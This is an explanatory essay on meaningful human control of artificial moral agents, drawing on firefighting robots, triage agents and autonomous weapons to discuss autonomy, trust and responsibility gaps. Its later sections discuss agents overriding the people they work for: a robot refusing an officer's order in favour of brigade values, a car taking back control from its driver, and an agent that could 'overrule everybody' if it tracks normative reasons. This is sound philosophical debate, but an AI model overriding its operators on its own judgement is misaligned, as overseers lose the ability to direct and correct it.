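# Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Moral Agents: How an Agent's Autonomy Affects Trust, Agreement and Responsibility

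## What artificial moral agents, autonomy and meaningful human control are

An artificial moral agent is a computer program or robot that recognises or makes decisions affecting people's welfare, rights or values. Researchers study how much such a machine should decide and how this affects the trust, control and responsibility of the people who work with it. Several of their examples come from firefighting, where robots are already in use. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe how the Rotterdam fire brigade sends robots into buildings too dangerous for its crews. The robots carry thermal cameras, temperature and explosion sensors and a fire hose, and firefighters still mostly steer them by remote control.

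Suppose such a robot finds a critically injured victim whom it cannot carry out. Firefighters could go in, but the building may collapse on them. The victim may die if nobody comes. The officer outside decides what to do if the robot only sends pictures and waits. But if the robot calculates that the risk is too high and drives on to the next room, it has made the decision itself, and the officer may never learn that there was a choice.

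Verhagen and colleagues call a situation morally sensitive when something one does, or might do, can directly or indirectly affect another's welfare, rights or values. The rescue clearly qualifies, as do some less obvious steps around it. The chapter *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including a decision not to act or to pass the choice to somebody else. By that definition, both the robot that drives on and the robot that calls the officer have made moral decisions.

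### Recognising a moral decision, making it and answering for it

Definitions of an artificial moral agent vary. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, a review of the philosophical literature, Reiter, Norman and colleagues start with a broad definition of software or a robot that can behave morally, or at least avoid behaving immorally. They add that the agent must interact with its surroundings, act without direct human input at the time, and adapt to different kinds of situations. A sprinkler that opens at a fixed temperature saves lives, but it cannot adapt, and few people would call it a moral agent.

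These criteria leave open how much of a moral decision the agent handles. An agent may be able to recognise that a decision is moral without being able to resolve it. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, illustrate the difference with a hospital in a pandemic, where two patients need intensive care and only one bed is free. An agent with a limited model of moral values can detect that the choice involves them and assigns both patients to the doctor. An agent with a complete model can choose between the patients itself. Van der Waa and colleagues reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for the second kind. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in the firefighting experiment they report in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, use the term more broadly, for agents that estimate how morally sensitive each decision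 is, make the less sensitive ones and pass the rest to a human. The broader usage seems more practical, because even an agent that only sorts decisions determines who makes them.

Making a decision also differs from carrying one out, though the line is blurred. Van Diggelen and colleagues give naval examples. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision when they launched it. A mine that explodes when it detects the acoustic signature of a certain ship is a harder case. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is harder still, because the order lets the machine interpret what a threat is. Much the same is true of a robot told to call for a rescue "when it is safe enough".

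*Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) defines accountability in terms of answerability, blame and liability, and responsibility as being in charge or being the cause of what happens. Dignum can therefore describe a machine that makes decisions as responsible but not accountable, because it can cause an outcome but cannot answer for it. Some philosophers hold that nothing counts as a moral agent unless others can hold it to account. Verhagen and colleagues accept that *full* moral agency would require this, and see a conflict with the aim of keeping a human accountable. In the experimental literature, the term "artificial moral agent" does not imply accountability, so it can apply to a robot even though blaming the robot would make no sense.

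Engineers can build these agents in several ways. They can constrain the machine's actions or its surroundings so that hard moral choices do not arise; Dignum's example is a smart highway on which the road infrastructure controls the cars. They can work from the top down by writing ethical principles into the decision procedure, such as a list of duties or a rule to bring about the best outcome for the most people. They can also work from the bottom up by letting the agent learn from how people behave and judge. Hybrids mix these methods, and the firefighting agents of 2025 are modest hybrids. Expert firefighters in Rotterdam named the features of a fire that matter most, 54 survey participants rated the moral sensitivity of described situations on a seven-point scale, and Verhagen and colleagues fitted simple regression formulas to the ratings. Fixed firefighting rules govern everything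 else the agents do.

### Who decides: autonomy levels and team designs

In this literature, an agent's autonomy is the share of decisions it makes without a person. Autonomy is different from capability. A sophisticated robot that only gives advice has little autonomy, while a crude one that follows a single rule and never consults anybody has a great deal.

The two agents in the firefighting experiment show the difference in numbers. They follow the same rules, detect victims at the same distance and need the same ten seconds to put out a large fire. For the decision to send in a rescuer, both predict moral sensitivity, *M*, on a scale from 0 to 6 with the same formula:

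*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

*R* is the number of minutes before the burning building collapses. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the safety threshold and a victim far from the source, *M* is 4.47. The less autonomous agent hands over every decision above 3.5, so the person decides. The more autonomous agent hands over only decisions above 5.0, so it makes this one itself. If only 20 minutes were left, *M* would be 5.47 and both agents would hand the decision to the person. Verhagen and colleagues label the two settings "low" and "high moral agency", but the second agent has no better grasp of morality than the first. It differs only in having a higher allocation threshold. The person can take a decision back from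 either agent.

Autonomy levels are commonly described by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person *in* the loop, the machine needs informed human approval for everything it does, as when a firefighter steers a robot by remote control. With a person *on* the loop, the machine acts while a supervisor watches and intervenes when necessary, for instance to overrule the robot's route. With the person *off* the loop, the robot explores the burning building and makes the moral decisions without an operator.

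These labels describe the person's position but not how the work is divided. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore describe three team designs for hospital triage, where patients are sorted by the care they will receive. In *decision support*, the agent advises and the person makes every decision. The agent needs no model of moral values because it draws on what other people decided in similar cases. However, it does not reduce the person's workload, and its advice may influence the person without their noticing.

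*Dynamic task allocation* divides decisions between the person and the agent during the task. The agent assigns the morally sensitive decisions to the person, handles the rest, and explains the division so that the person can change it. To do this, the agent needs a good enough model of human values to detect when they are at stake. The person also needs time to review the division before the agent acts, or they cannot really change it. The term is used for other arrangements too. When Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) returned to the triage task in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, they described this design as one in which the human assigns some of the patients to the agent.

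In *supervised autonomy* the person instructs the agent beforehand and the agent then makes every decision. The instruction can be quite limited. In the 2021 triage study it was a questionnaire on whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority, and each answer could move the patient's score by a quarter of a point. The person watches the agent work mainly to instruct it better next time, so despite its name this design is closer to having the person off the loop than on it. Van der Waa and colleagues propose it for tasks that move too fast for people, or where the connection to the machine is unreliable.

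Applied to the victim in the burning building, the designs work out as follows.

| Team design | What the agent does | Who decides on the rescue | When the person exercises control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Reports the dangers and advises | The person | At every decision |
| Dynamic task allocation | Estimates the moral sensitivity and assigns the decision | The person if the estimate is high, otherwise the agent, unless the person changes the division | During the task |
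| Supervised autonomy | Applies the values that the person gave it | The agent | Before the task, and again before the next one |

Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem comes up, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. Prior control leaves time to think, but the person knows less about the situation that will arise. During real-time control, the person knows the facts but may not have time to think them through. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect that the best systems will usually combine the two, with people making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and making adjustments at the last minute.

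### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, review the objections to such weapons. Critics doubt that the machines can tell civilians from combatants as the laws of war require. Some think it is wrong in principle to give any machine power over life and death. Others fear a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. The campaign group Article 36 and others responded with the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and thus morally responsible for them. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond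 meaningful human control.

Governments have not turned the principle into a treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

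Control is called "meaningful" because a human can be present without having much control. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop but controls almost nothing. Even someone with real power to intervene may misjudge what the machine can do, or be unable to respond properly under pressure. However, a person need not approve each action to have meaningful control. Van den Bosch and colleagues allow indirect control, provided that the human can avert violations of moral standards and accepts full responsibility for the team's decisions. They also note that the field has no shared definition of meaningful human control. Most of the later work refers to the account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who meant it to apply to cars and care robots as well as weapons.

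Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of ordinary human responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail the first requirement, because they can see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to do it. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second, because they act on someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions that it must meet to be under meaningful human control.

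The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery lie between the person and the effect. It must respond to the relevant facts as well. To spell out what responding means, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to follow the truth across situations that might have occurred and did not. For the firefighting robot this gives a set of conditionals:

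- If there were a victim behind the door, the robot would register one.
- If there were no victim, it would not.
- If the moral reasons of the people in control were different, the robot's behaviour would differ accordingly.

A system does not satisfy the condition just by having been right so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that had separated wolves from huskies without error. Someone then examined how it worked and found that it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

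The condition requires that the reasons be human but does not specify whose. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's, and philosophers dispute which should count. The reasons also do not have to be good. A commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has that weapon under meaningful human control, and is culpable because of that control.

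Under the *tracing condition*, at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example satisfies the condition, although everyone is competent at something and means no harm.

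### Trust and responsibility

An officer might trust the robot in two ways. *Capacity trust* is the belief that it is competent and reliable, for example that it will find the victims and read the temperature correctly. *Moral trust* is the belief that it is ethical and sincere. An officer can have one without the other, just as someone may rely on a surveyor's measurements but not on the surveyor's honesty. Verhagen and colleagues measured each kind in 2025 with eight one-word items, which participants rated from 0 to 7. Participants could also answer that a word "does not fit", which excluded the item from the average. Someone who thinks a robot can be neither sincere nor insincere therefore did not have to invent a score.

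"Responsibility" can refer to a fact about a person, a feeling or a verdict. Whether someone is in fact morally responsible for an outcome depends on two conditions. The control condition, which some authors call the causal condition, requires that the outcome depended on the person in the right way. Causing the outcome is not enough, as the cases of phobia and brainwashing show. The knowledge condition requires that the person was aware of what they were doing, including its probable consequences and moral significance. An officer who sends a crew in based on a false temperature reading, with no reason to doubt it, meets the control condition but not the knowledge condition. If an officer sees on the screen that the robot is about to abandon a victim, but the officer's command to stop arrives too late, only the knowledge condition is met.

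Neither officer is necessarily excused, because responsibility can go back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is still to blame for choosing to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators similarly have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the officer had no fair chance to discover that the stop command was slow, responsibility may lie with the people who built the robot.

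*Feeling* responsible is a state of mind that people can have without meeting either condition. The officer whose command came too late may feel guilty for years. Being *held* responsible depends on a judgement, made by other people or by the person themselves. An inquiry may divide the blame among the officer, the manufacturer and the fire brigade, and may do so wrongly. Reiter and colleagues report that people sometimes blame the machine too, particularly when they perceive the harm as intentional. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whose scheme Reiter and colleagues adopt, divides responsibility differently, into behaving in socially acceptable ways, having a duty, and being a fitting target for other people's responses.

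Questionnaires can measure felt and assigned responsibility, but establishing who is in fact responsible takes an argument about control and knowledge in the particular case. Felt responsibility still affects control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system may fall outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not regard its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty. An officer who regards the rescue decision as the robot's therefore has less control over it, even with a working stop button.

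## The view that people should make the morally sensitive decisions

Leaving the rescue decision to the officer is the simplest way to stop it from becoming the robot's. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues doubted that fully autonomous artificial moral agents were feasible or desirable in teams with people, and proposed that people make all the moral decisions and robots make the rest. Van Diggelen and colleagues similarly hold that in military teams, people should be able to make every moral decision and machines should make none.

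The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must be able to answer for a decision that affects people's welfare, rights or values.
2. An artificial agent cannot answer for anything.
3. A person can fairly answer only for what they understand and can influence.
4. People should therefore make the morally sensitive decisions, with enough time and information to make them properly.

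The claim that agents cannot answer for their decisions is partly a legal one. Verhagen and colleagues point out that robots have no legal position. The claim about understanding and influence restates the knowledge and control conditions of moral responsibility.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because an officer might understand the robot and be able to influence it without making each decision. Ruling this out requires showing that once a machine decides for itself, nobody understands or controls it well enough to be responsible for the result. The responsibility-gap argument is meant to show this.

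Accountability aside, Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that people should make these decisions because machines lack the evolutionary background and the capacity to appreciate a decision's emotional impact. A machine can therefore help a person with a moral task but cannot perform it as a person would.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over both control of it and responsibility for it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody would blame the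 technician, and society bears the cost.

A machine that learns while in use does not fit this division. Matthias imagines that the Mars vehicle stores pictures of the terrain it crosses, records how difficult each crossing was, and uses this information to choose its own route. If the vehicle then falls into a hole, no command from the operator caused the accident. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Some learning systems improve by trial and error, so their designers have to permit mistakes. Matthias concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict such machines well enough to be justly held responsible for them.

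In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not foresee what a system that learns would choose. Holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. The commander accepted a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less the commander controls the result. Sparrow argues that the aircraft cannot be held responsible either, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that could move others to sympathy or remorse, and no foreseeable machine has that capacity.

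Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow thinks the least respect an army owes its enemies is that someone can take responsibility for killing them. If nobody can, using the weapon wrongs its victims, and blaming the commander anyway wrongs the commander.

Neither philosopher thinks that leaving the decisions to people is always an option. Sparrow accepts that requiring an operator to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because combat is fast and communication links are weak. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to label an aircraft as friend or foe. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without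 an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. He calls instead for changes in moral practice and legislation.

The argument also applies poorly to the firefighting agents of 2025, which follow fixed rules and short formulas. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct a system that stores its knowledge as explicit rules. An officer supervising one of these agents may lack the time or attention to do this, but the agent's behaviour is predictable in principle.

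### Philosophers who deny that the gap exists or matters

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for a harm leads back to a human, there is no gap. If it does not, and a machine cannot be a fitting target of blame, then nobody is a fitting target and it is a mistake to demand one. This seems right about a harm that has already happened, but one can accept it and still agree with Sparrow about an earlier choice, that an army should not adopt a weapon that will leave nobody to answer for its killings.

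Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the argument further by asking when a gap occurs. Königs describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted what the vehicle would do, but is plainly to blame for not taking more care. Anyone who knowingly runs a high risk or intends the harm is also to blame. A gap could therefore arise only if everyone took due care and the machine's autonomy was what excused them. Königs does not rule this out, but asks what conduct would be blameworthy with a conventional machine and blameless with an autonomous one. Matthias's Mars vehicle is not an example, because nobody was responsible for losing the remote-controlled version either.

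Königs also argues that any gaps that do occur need not worry us much, because they would neither have disastrous consequences by encouraging harmful behaviour nor make it unjust to use autonomous systems in war. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about how to define "gap". Königs grants that if a gap means a problematic absence of responsibility, the claim should simply be that there are none. Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps.

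Other critics think the problem lies elsewhere. *Find the Gap*, an article on AI and responsible agency, notes that people routinely lack full knowledge and control in their dealings with one another and still make sense of moral responsibility. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, hold that some harms caused by machines are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the others. They think the important question is whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk.

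If the critics are right, someone can often answer for a machine's decision without having made it, so the argument no longer shows that the officer must decide on the rescue. It still bears on what due care requires. A fire brigade may be negligent if it knows that its robot judges danger crudely and still lets it abandon victims without asking anyone. A careful brigade would therefore leave the sensitive decisions to people as a precaution. The conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) points out that even sceptics have a practical interest in how teams arrange control, since they can admit that it is difficult to work out who is to blame when people use highly complex systems. An inquiry into a death will go better if the brigade settled beforehand who was to decide what.

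### Dynamic task allocation as the practical proposal

A firefighter who has to approve everything a robot does gains little from its autonomy. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose dynamic task allocation, in which the robot makes the routine decisions and the firefighter focuses on the morally sensitive ones.

One of the choices in the 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues was whether the robot should keep searching for victims or switch to putting out fires. With 100 minutes left before the building collapses and the source of the fire known, the predicted moral sensitivity is 0.57 if nobody is inside and 5.20 if there is one victim. Both the less and the more autonomous agent would decide for themselves if the building is empty, but call the person if there is a victim.

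The proposal requires that the robot be good enough at identifying morally sensitive situations, that its explanations make the operator more aware of the moral stakes, and that they not bias the operator's decision. Raising awareness without introducing bias is difficult. A message that dwells on the danger to the crew gives the officer important information, but may also bias the decision against the victim. One version of the 2025 agents listed possible good and bad consequences of both options. Another showed how much each feature of the fire had contributed to the estimate.

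Explanations matter most when the robot makes a decision itself, because if it should have handed a serious decision to the operator, the mistake goes uncorrected unless the operator notices. If it hands over a trivial decision by mistake, the operator loses some time.

Verhagen and colleagues list as advantages that the robot reduces the operator's workload, that the operator controls all the morally sensitive decisions, and that the explanations help the operator understand the robot accurately. They also acknowledge that the operator does not make every decision, that reading explanations takes time, and that an operator with too much or too little to do may overlook a moral decision that the robot has wrongly kept. The operator therefore controls all the sensitive decisions only if the estimates are accurate and the operator is attentive. By 2025 Verhagen and colleagues described the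 division more modestly, with the agent making the less sensitive decisions instead of only the non-moral ones.

### The objection that people may be overloaded

A person who is assigned a decision may still be unable to make it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver lacks the time and situational awareness to respond, and may become the scapegoat for a bad design.

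People who would work with such machines share the concern. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers use virtual reality to rehearse a mission with robots after an explosion in a block of flats. Several said that control was important but should not increase their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robot's activities.

Dynamic task allocation should lighten the person's load because the agent hands over only some decisions, and the threshold determines how many. In the firefighting simulation, the agent with a threshold of 5.0 handed over about 19% of decisions, and the one with a threshold of 3.5 about 71%. A fire brigade can lighten the load by raising the threshold, but the agent then makes more of the moral decisions.

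Prior control can also reduce people's workload. In an example from van Diggelen and colleagues, an operator forbids a surveillance drone from flying low over civilians, and so does not have to choose each time between the civilians' privacy and a thorough search.

Verhagen and colleagues discussed operator overload with a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control. All five felt that an overloaded operator missing a moral decision indicates a lack of such control. One described it as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". This was a single discussion among specialists, but their opinion fits the argument, which requires that people be able to influence what they are held responsible for. If nobody would have enough time to decide, the view supports deciding in advance or keeping the robot out of that situation, rather than putting an officer nominally in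 charge.

### The objection that detecting a moral decision is already a moral judgement

An agent that can tell which decisions are morally sensitive must have some model of what matters and how much. Van Diggelen and colleagues define moral decisions broadly enough to include passing a choice to somebody else. Under that definition, the agent makes moral decisions constantly, which breaks their own rule that people should make the morally sensitive ones.

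The 2025 formulas show how much can depend on the sorting. One estimates how morally sensitive it is to send in firefighters to locate the source of the fire. Compared with an empty building, one victim adds 3.76 to the estimate, while several victims add only 3.26. With 110 minutes left and the temperature close to the safety threshold, the result is 5.14 for one victim and 4.64 for several. So the more autonomous agent would consult the person when one life is at stake but decide alone when several are. This exact case did not come up in the simulation, and the numbers come from people's own ratings, but it is hard to think of a moral reason for this difference.

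Van Diggelen and colleagues reply that a "light form of moral agency" can be useful, in which the machine recognises moral sensitivity and leaves the decision to a human. Without it, a person would have to watch the machine all the time, for example by following the surveillance drone's whole flight to notice when civilians appear, and people do such dull work badly. The reply is convincing for the decisions that the machine hands over, but it does not cover those that the machine keeps, because the machine decides for itself when its estimate of moral sensitivity is low.

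A better reply is that the moral judgement belongs to the firefighters and survey participants whose answers shaped the formulas, and to the researchers who chose the thresholds. Verhagen and colleagues set the two thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point above which participants became uncomfortable with an agent deciding. They acknowledge there is no ground truth about when an agent should hand over a decision. But anyone can read the formulas, find the oddity about several victims and correct it. This would be much harder with a model that kept learning while in use, and Matthias's argument would apply again.

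People who give this reply can no longer say that machines make no moral decisions. They have to say that people should make the most sensitive decisions as they arise and decide in advance how machines will make the rest.

### What the view predicts

If the argument is sound, people should have more meaningful control over an agent that decides less. They should also feel more responsible for what the team does, because they make more of the decisions and know more about them. But an officer overloaded with decisions may feel responsible for all of them and control few.

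Higher trust and agreement do not follow from the premises. Verhagen and colleagues expected them because people prefer collaboration and do not experience supervising an autonomous moral agent as collaboration. Before the 2025 experiment, they registered the predictions that people would have more capacity trust, moral trust and meaningful control with the less autonomous agent, and would agree with it more than with the other agent when both explained the potential consequences. They registered no separate prediction about felt responsibility, which they measured as one component of control. The prediction about capacity trust was the boldest, since both agents are equally good at fighting fires, and it was the only prediction about autonomy that the results did not support.

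Verhagen and colleagues predicted that explaining potential consequences would increase people's control but lower their trust in the more autonomous agent and their agreement with it. On this view, lower trust can be a good sign. An officer who learns that the robot is about to decide whether a crew risks its life has a reason to trust it less and take the decision back.

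## The view that an agent can decide alone and still be under human control

Before its robot enters a building, a fire brigade can decide how much danger a rescue justifies. Suppose it instructs the robot to call for a crew if the building is expected to stand for at least another 30 minutes, and otherwise to drive on. The robot finds a victim when the building is expected to stand for only 20 more minutes, and drives on without asking the officer. Nobody intervened, but the robot followed the brigade's judgement of how much its crews should risk.

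On this view, a system can be under meaningful human control without anyone stepping in, because it can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to people's moral reasons. If the brigade had been willing to accept more danger, it would have set the limit at 15 minutes and the robot would have called for a crew. A robot that waits for a command may meet the tracking condition less well, since a tired or hurried officer can act against both the brigade's values and the officer's own.

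Van der Waa and colleagues accept that an agent can carry out all of a team's actions and still be under meaningful human control. They require that its behaviour fit people's moral values and the ethical guidelines, and that people experience control, for example by instructing the agent and then seeing it follow their instructions. Good behaviour alone is weak evidence of control because, as Van den Bosch and colleagues point out, a team may comply with guidelines by coincidence.

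### How people control an agent before it acts

Prior control begins with people stating their values. In the triage study, they did this through a questionnaire. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for agents that plan and carry out long series of actions with little supervision. In its example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour, so she would gain little from it if she had to approve each reply. If she only occasionally checked the overall pattern, she might find out too late that the agent had been sending out confidential manuscripts.

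She therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*. It sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand control back to a person. Much of it comes from her roles. As a supervisor she must make time for students, and as a member of an institution she must keep unpublished work confidential.

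Engineers then build the agenda into the agent. They can train the agent to respond to the considerations, limit what it can do regardless of its dispositions, or add monitors that stop it or call a person. Whichever method they use, a change to the agenda has to change what the agent does.

People also limit where the agent may act alone. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval. Navies let it do this only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. An army could allow armed land robots on open battlefields but ban them from cities, where civilians are more likely to be. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the set of conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its *moral operational design domain*. A system that is both very harmful and very unpredictable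 may have no such conditions, which amounts to a ban.

Finally, people review what the agent did and revise its instructions. After a week, the head of the research group looks through the meetings that her agent declined. Each refusal had a good reason, such as a slot that was already taken, but most of them went to students, who tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down how much supervising students matters to her, so she adds it to the instructions. She might not have noticed the pattern if she had approved the refusals one by one, so in this case prior control with a review could give her more control than approving each decision.

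Van Diggelen and colleagues' military team designs spread this work over people and time. In one design, several people instruct the machine at different stages, much as a commander plans a mission and a briefing officer makes the plan more specific. Another design adds a human decision at the last moment. In the most autonomous design, a surveillance drone has its own computational model of morality and works out, without a briefing, how low it may fly over civilians.

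That last design is hard to reconcile with van Diggelen and colleagues' rule that machines should make no moral decisions, because a drone that chooses its height in a situation nobody foresaw is not just carrying out a human decision. They suggest that one might call the drone's decisions indirectly human-controlled if all the values in the model come from people. It seems more straightforward to admit that the drone makes moral decisions and to argue that people can still control it.

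### When nobody can decide in time

Supervised autonomy suits tasks where people are too slow or the connection is unreliable. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of underground search and rescue. Van Diggelen and colleagues add cases where an enemy jams the radio link or a swarm has more robots than there are operators. They think building in human values might be the only feasible way to control highly capable machines in complex settings.

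A firefighting robot that loses contact in a basement can wait, turn back or continue the search, and whichever it does will follow from a choice that somebody made earlier. Even a rule that the robot must stop when it loses contact is a form of prior control, and that rule could result in a victim's death.

But the brigade could also leave the robot outside, so the lack of an alternative doesn't show that prior control is good enough. Van den Bosch and colleagues claim only that people can keep some level of control by defining in advance when and how a machine may act. They warn that an agent has to improvise when its instructions give no clear answer, and may then act against people's values. Triage guidelines that favour younger and fitter patients, for example, would not settle the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one.

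Baum and colleagues answer that the agenda should require the agent to call a person when it is uncertain or the situation is new. They present anticipatory oversight as a complement to real-time intervention. But the agent cannot call a person in the cases where prior control is the only option. The brigade then needs a default for unforeseen situations, and "be cautious" is not an adequate default, because being cautious about the crew's safety may mean abandoning the victim.

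### Which reasons the agent has to respond to

How much autonomy the tracking condition permits depends on what counts as a reason. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders people's reasons by how close they are to the action. When a self-driving car steers right, the closest reason is the driver's intention to leave the motorway. Her plan to get home safely, her wish to go to bed early and her aim of doing well at work are more distant, as are laws and social norms.

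They propose that the car should act on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her automated car because she feels like driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control, because her wish to drive has come to conflict with her plan to get home safely.

Baum and colleagues hold that distant reasons matter more than near ones, so a highly autonomous agent can be under better control than an obedient one. If near reasons matter more, such an agent has little chance of being under control, because nobody forms an intention about each thing it does. Baum and colleagues regard the normative agenda as a way of making distant reasons explicit enough for an agent to follow. The drawback is that the agent may sometimes have to disobey. For example, a robot that puts the brigade's values first would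 refuse an officer's order to leave a victim whom the brigade wants saved. The brigade would then have more control over the robot, and the officer would have less.

Veluwenkamp (2022) raises a different problem in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. He argues that intentions, plans and goals are not strictly reasons. A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. People can be mistaken in this way about their distant aims as well as their immediate intentions.

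Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind meaningful human control are about such reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, namely an irresistible desire and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping.

High autonomy is easier to defend if the tracking condition concerns normative reasons. Suppose an officer wrongly believes a fire has cooled and orders a crew in. A robot that tracks motivating reasons passes on the order, while one that tracks normative reasons responds to the actual temperature, perhaps more reliably than the officer. In the extreme case, however, an agent could overrule everybody and still satisfy the tracking condition, provided it was right. This reading also implies that an unlawful weapon knowingly used by a commander is not under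 meaningful human control, because it does not respond to the facts that count against firing, even though the commander seems plainly to blame.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. The car's makers could avoid the problem by not letting it judge the passenger's choice of destination.

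Kozlovski's main objection, that reasons often do not single out one option as the best, is harder to avoid. In such cases it would be wrong to treat the options as equally good and toss a coin. An officer faced with a mutiny over unpaid wages may have good reasons to negotiate and good reasons to punish, but no common unit for weighing them. A program could assign a number to each reason and calculate an answer, but the precision would be false. Much the same may be true of weighing one victim's life against a moderate risk to three firefighters. If people's reasons leave the choice open, an agent that tracks them perfectly must still settle the matter in some other way. Kozlovski mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal that people settle such cases by committing themselves to one option. A brigade could do so in advance for the cases it foresees.

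### Whether tracing alone should settle who is responsible

Another difficulty is that normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. On this view, a robot that responds to the reasons for saving a victim responds to the officer's reasons, the designer's and everyone else's, so tracking cannot show which of them controls the robot or should answer for it. Veluwenkamp imagines a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. If it kills someone unjustly, knowing its goal does not help to identify who is responsible.

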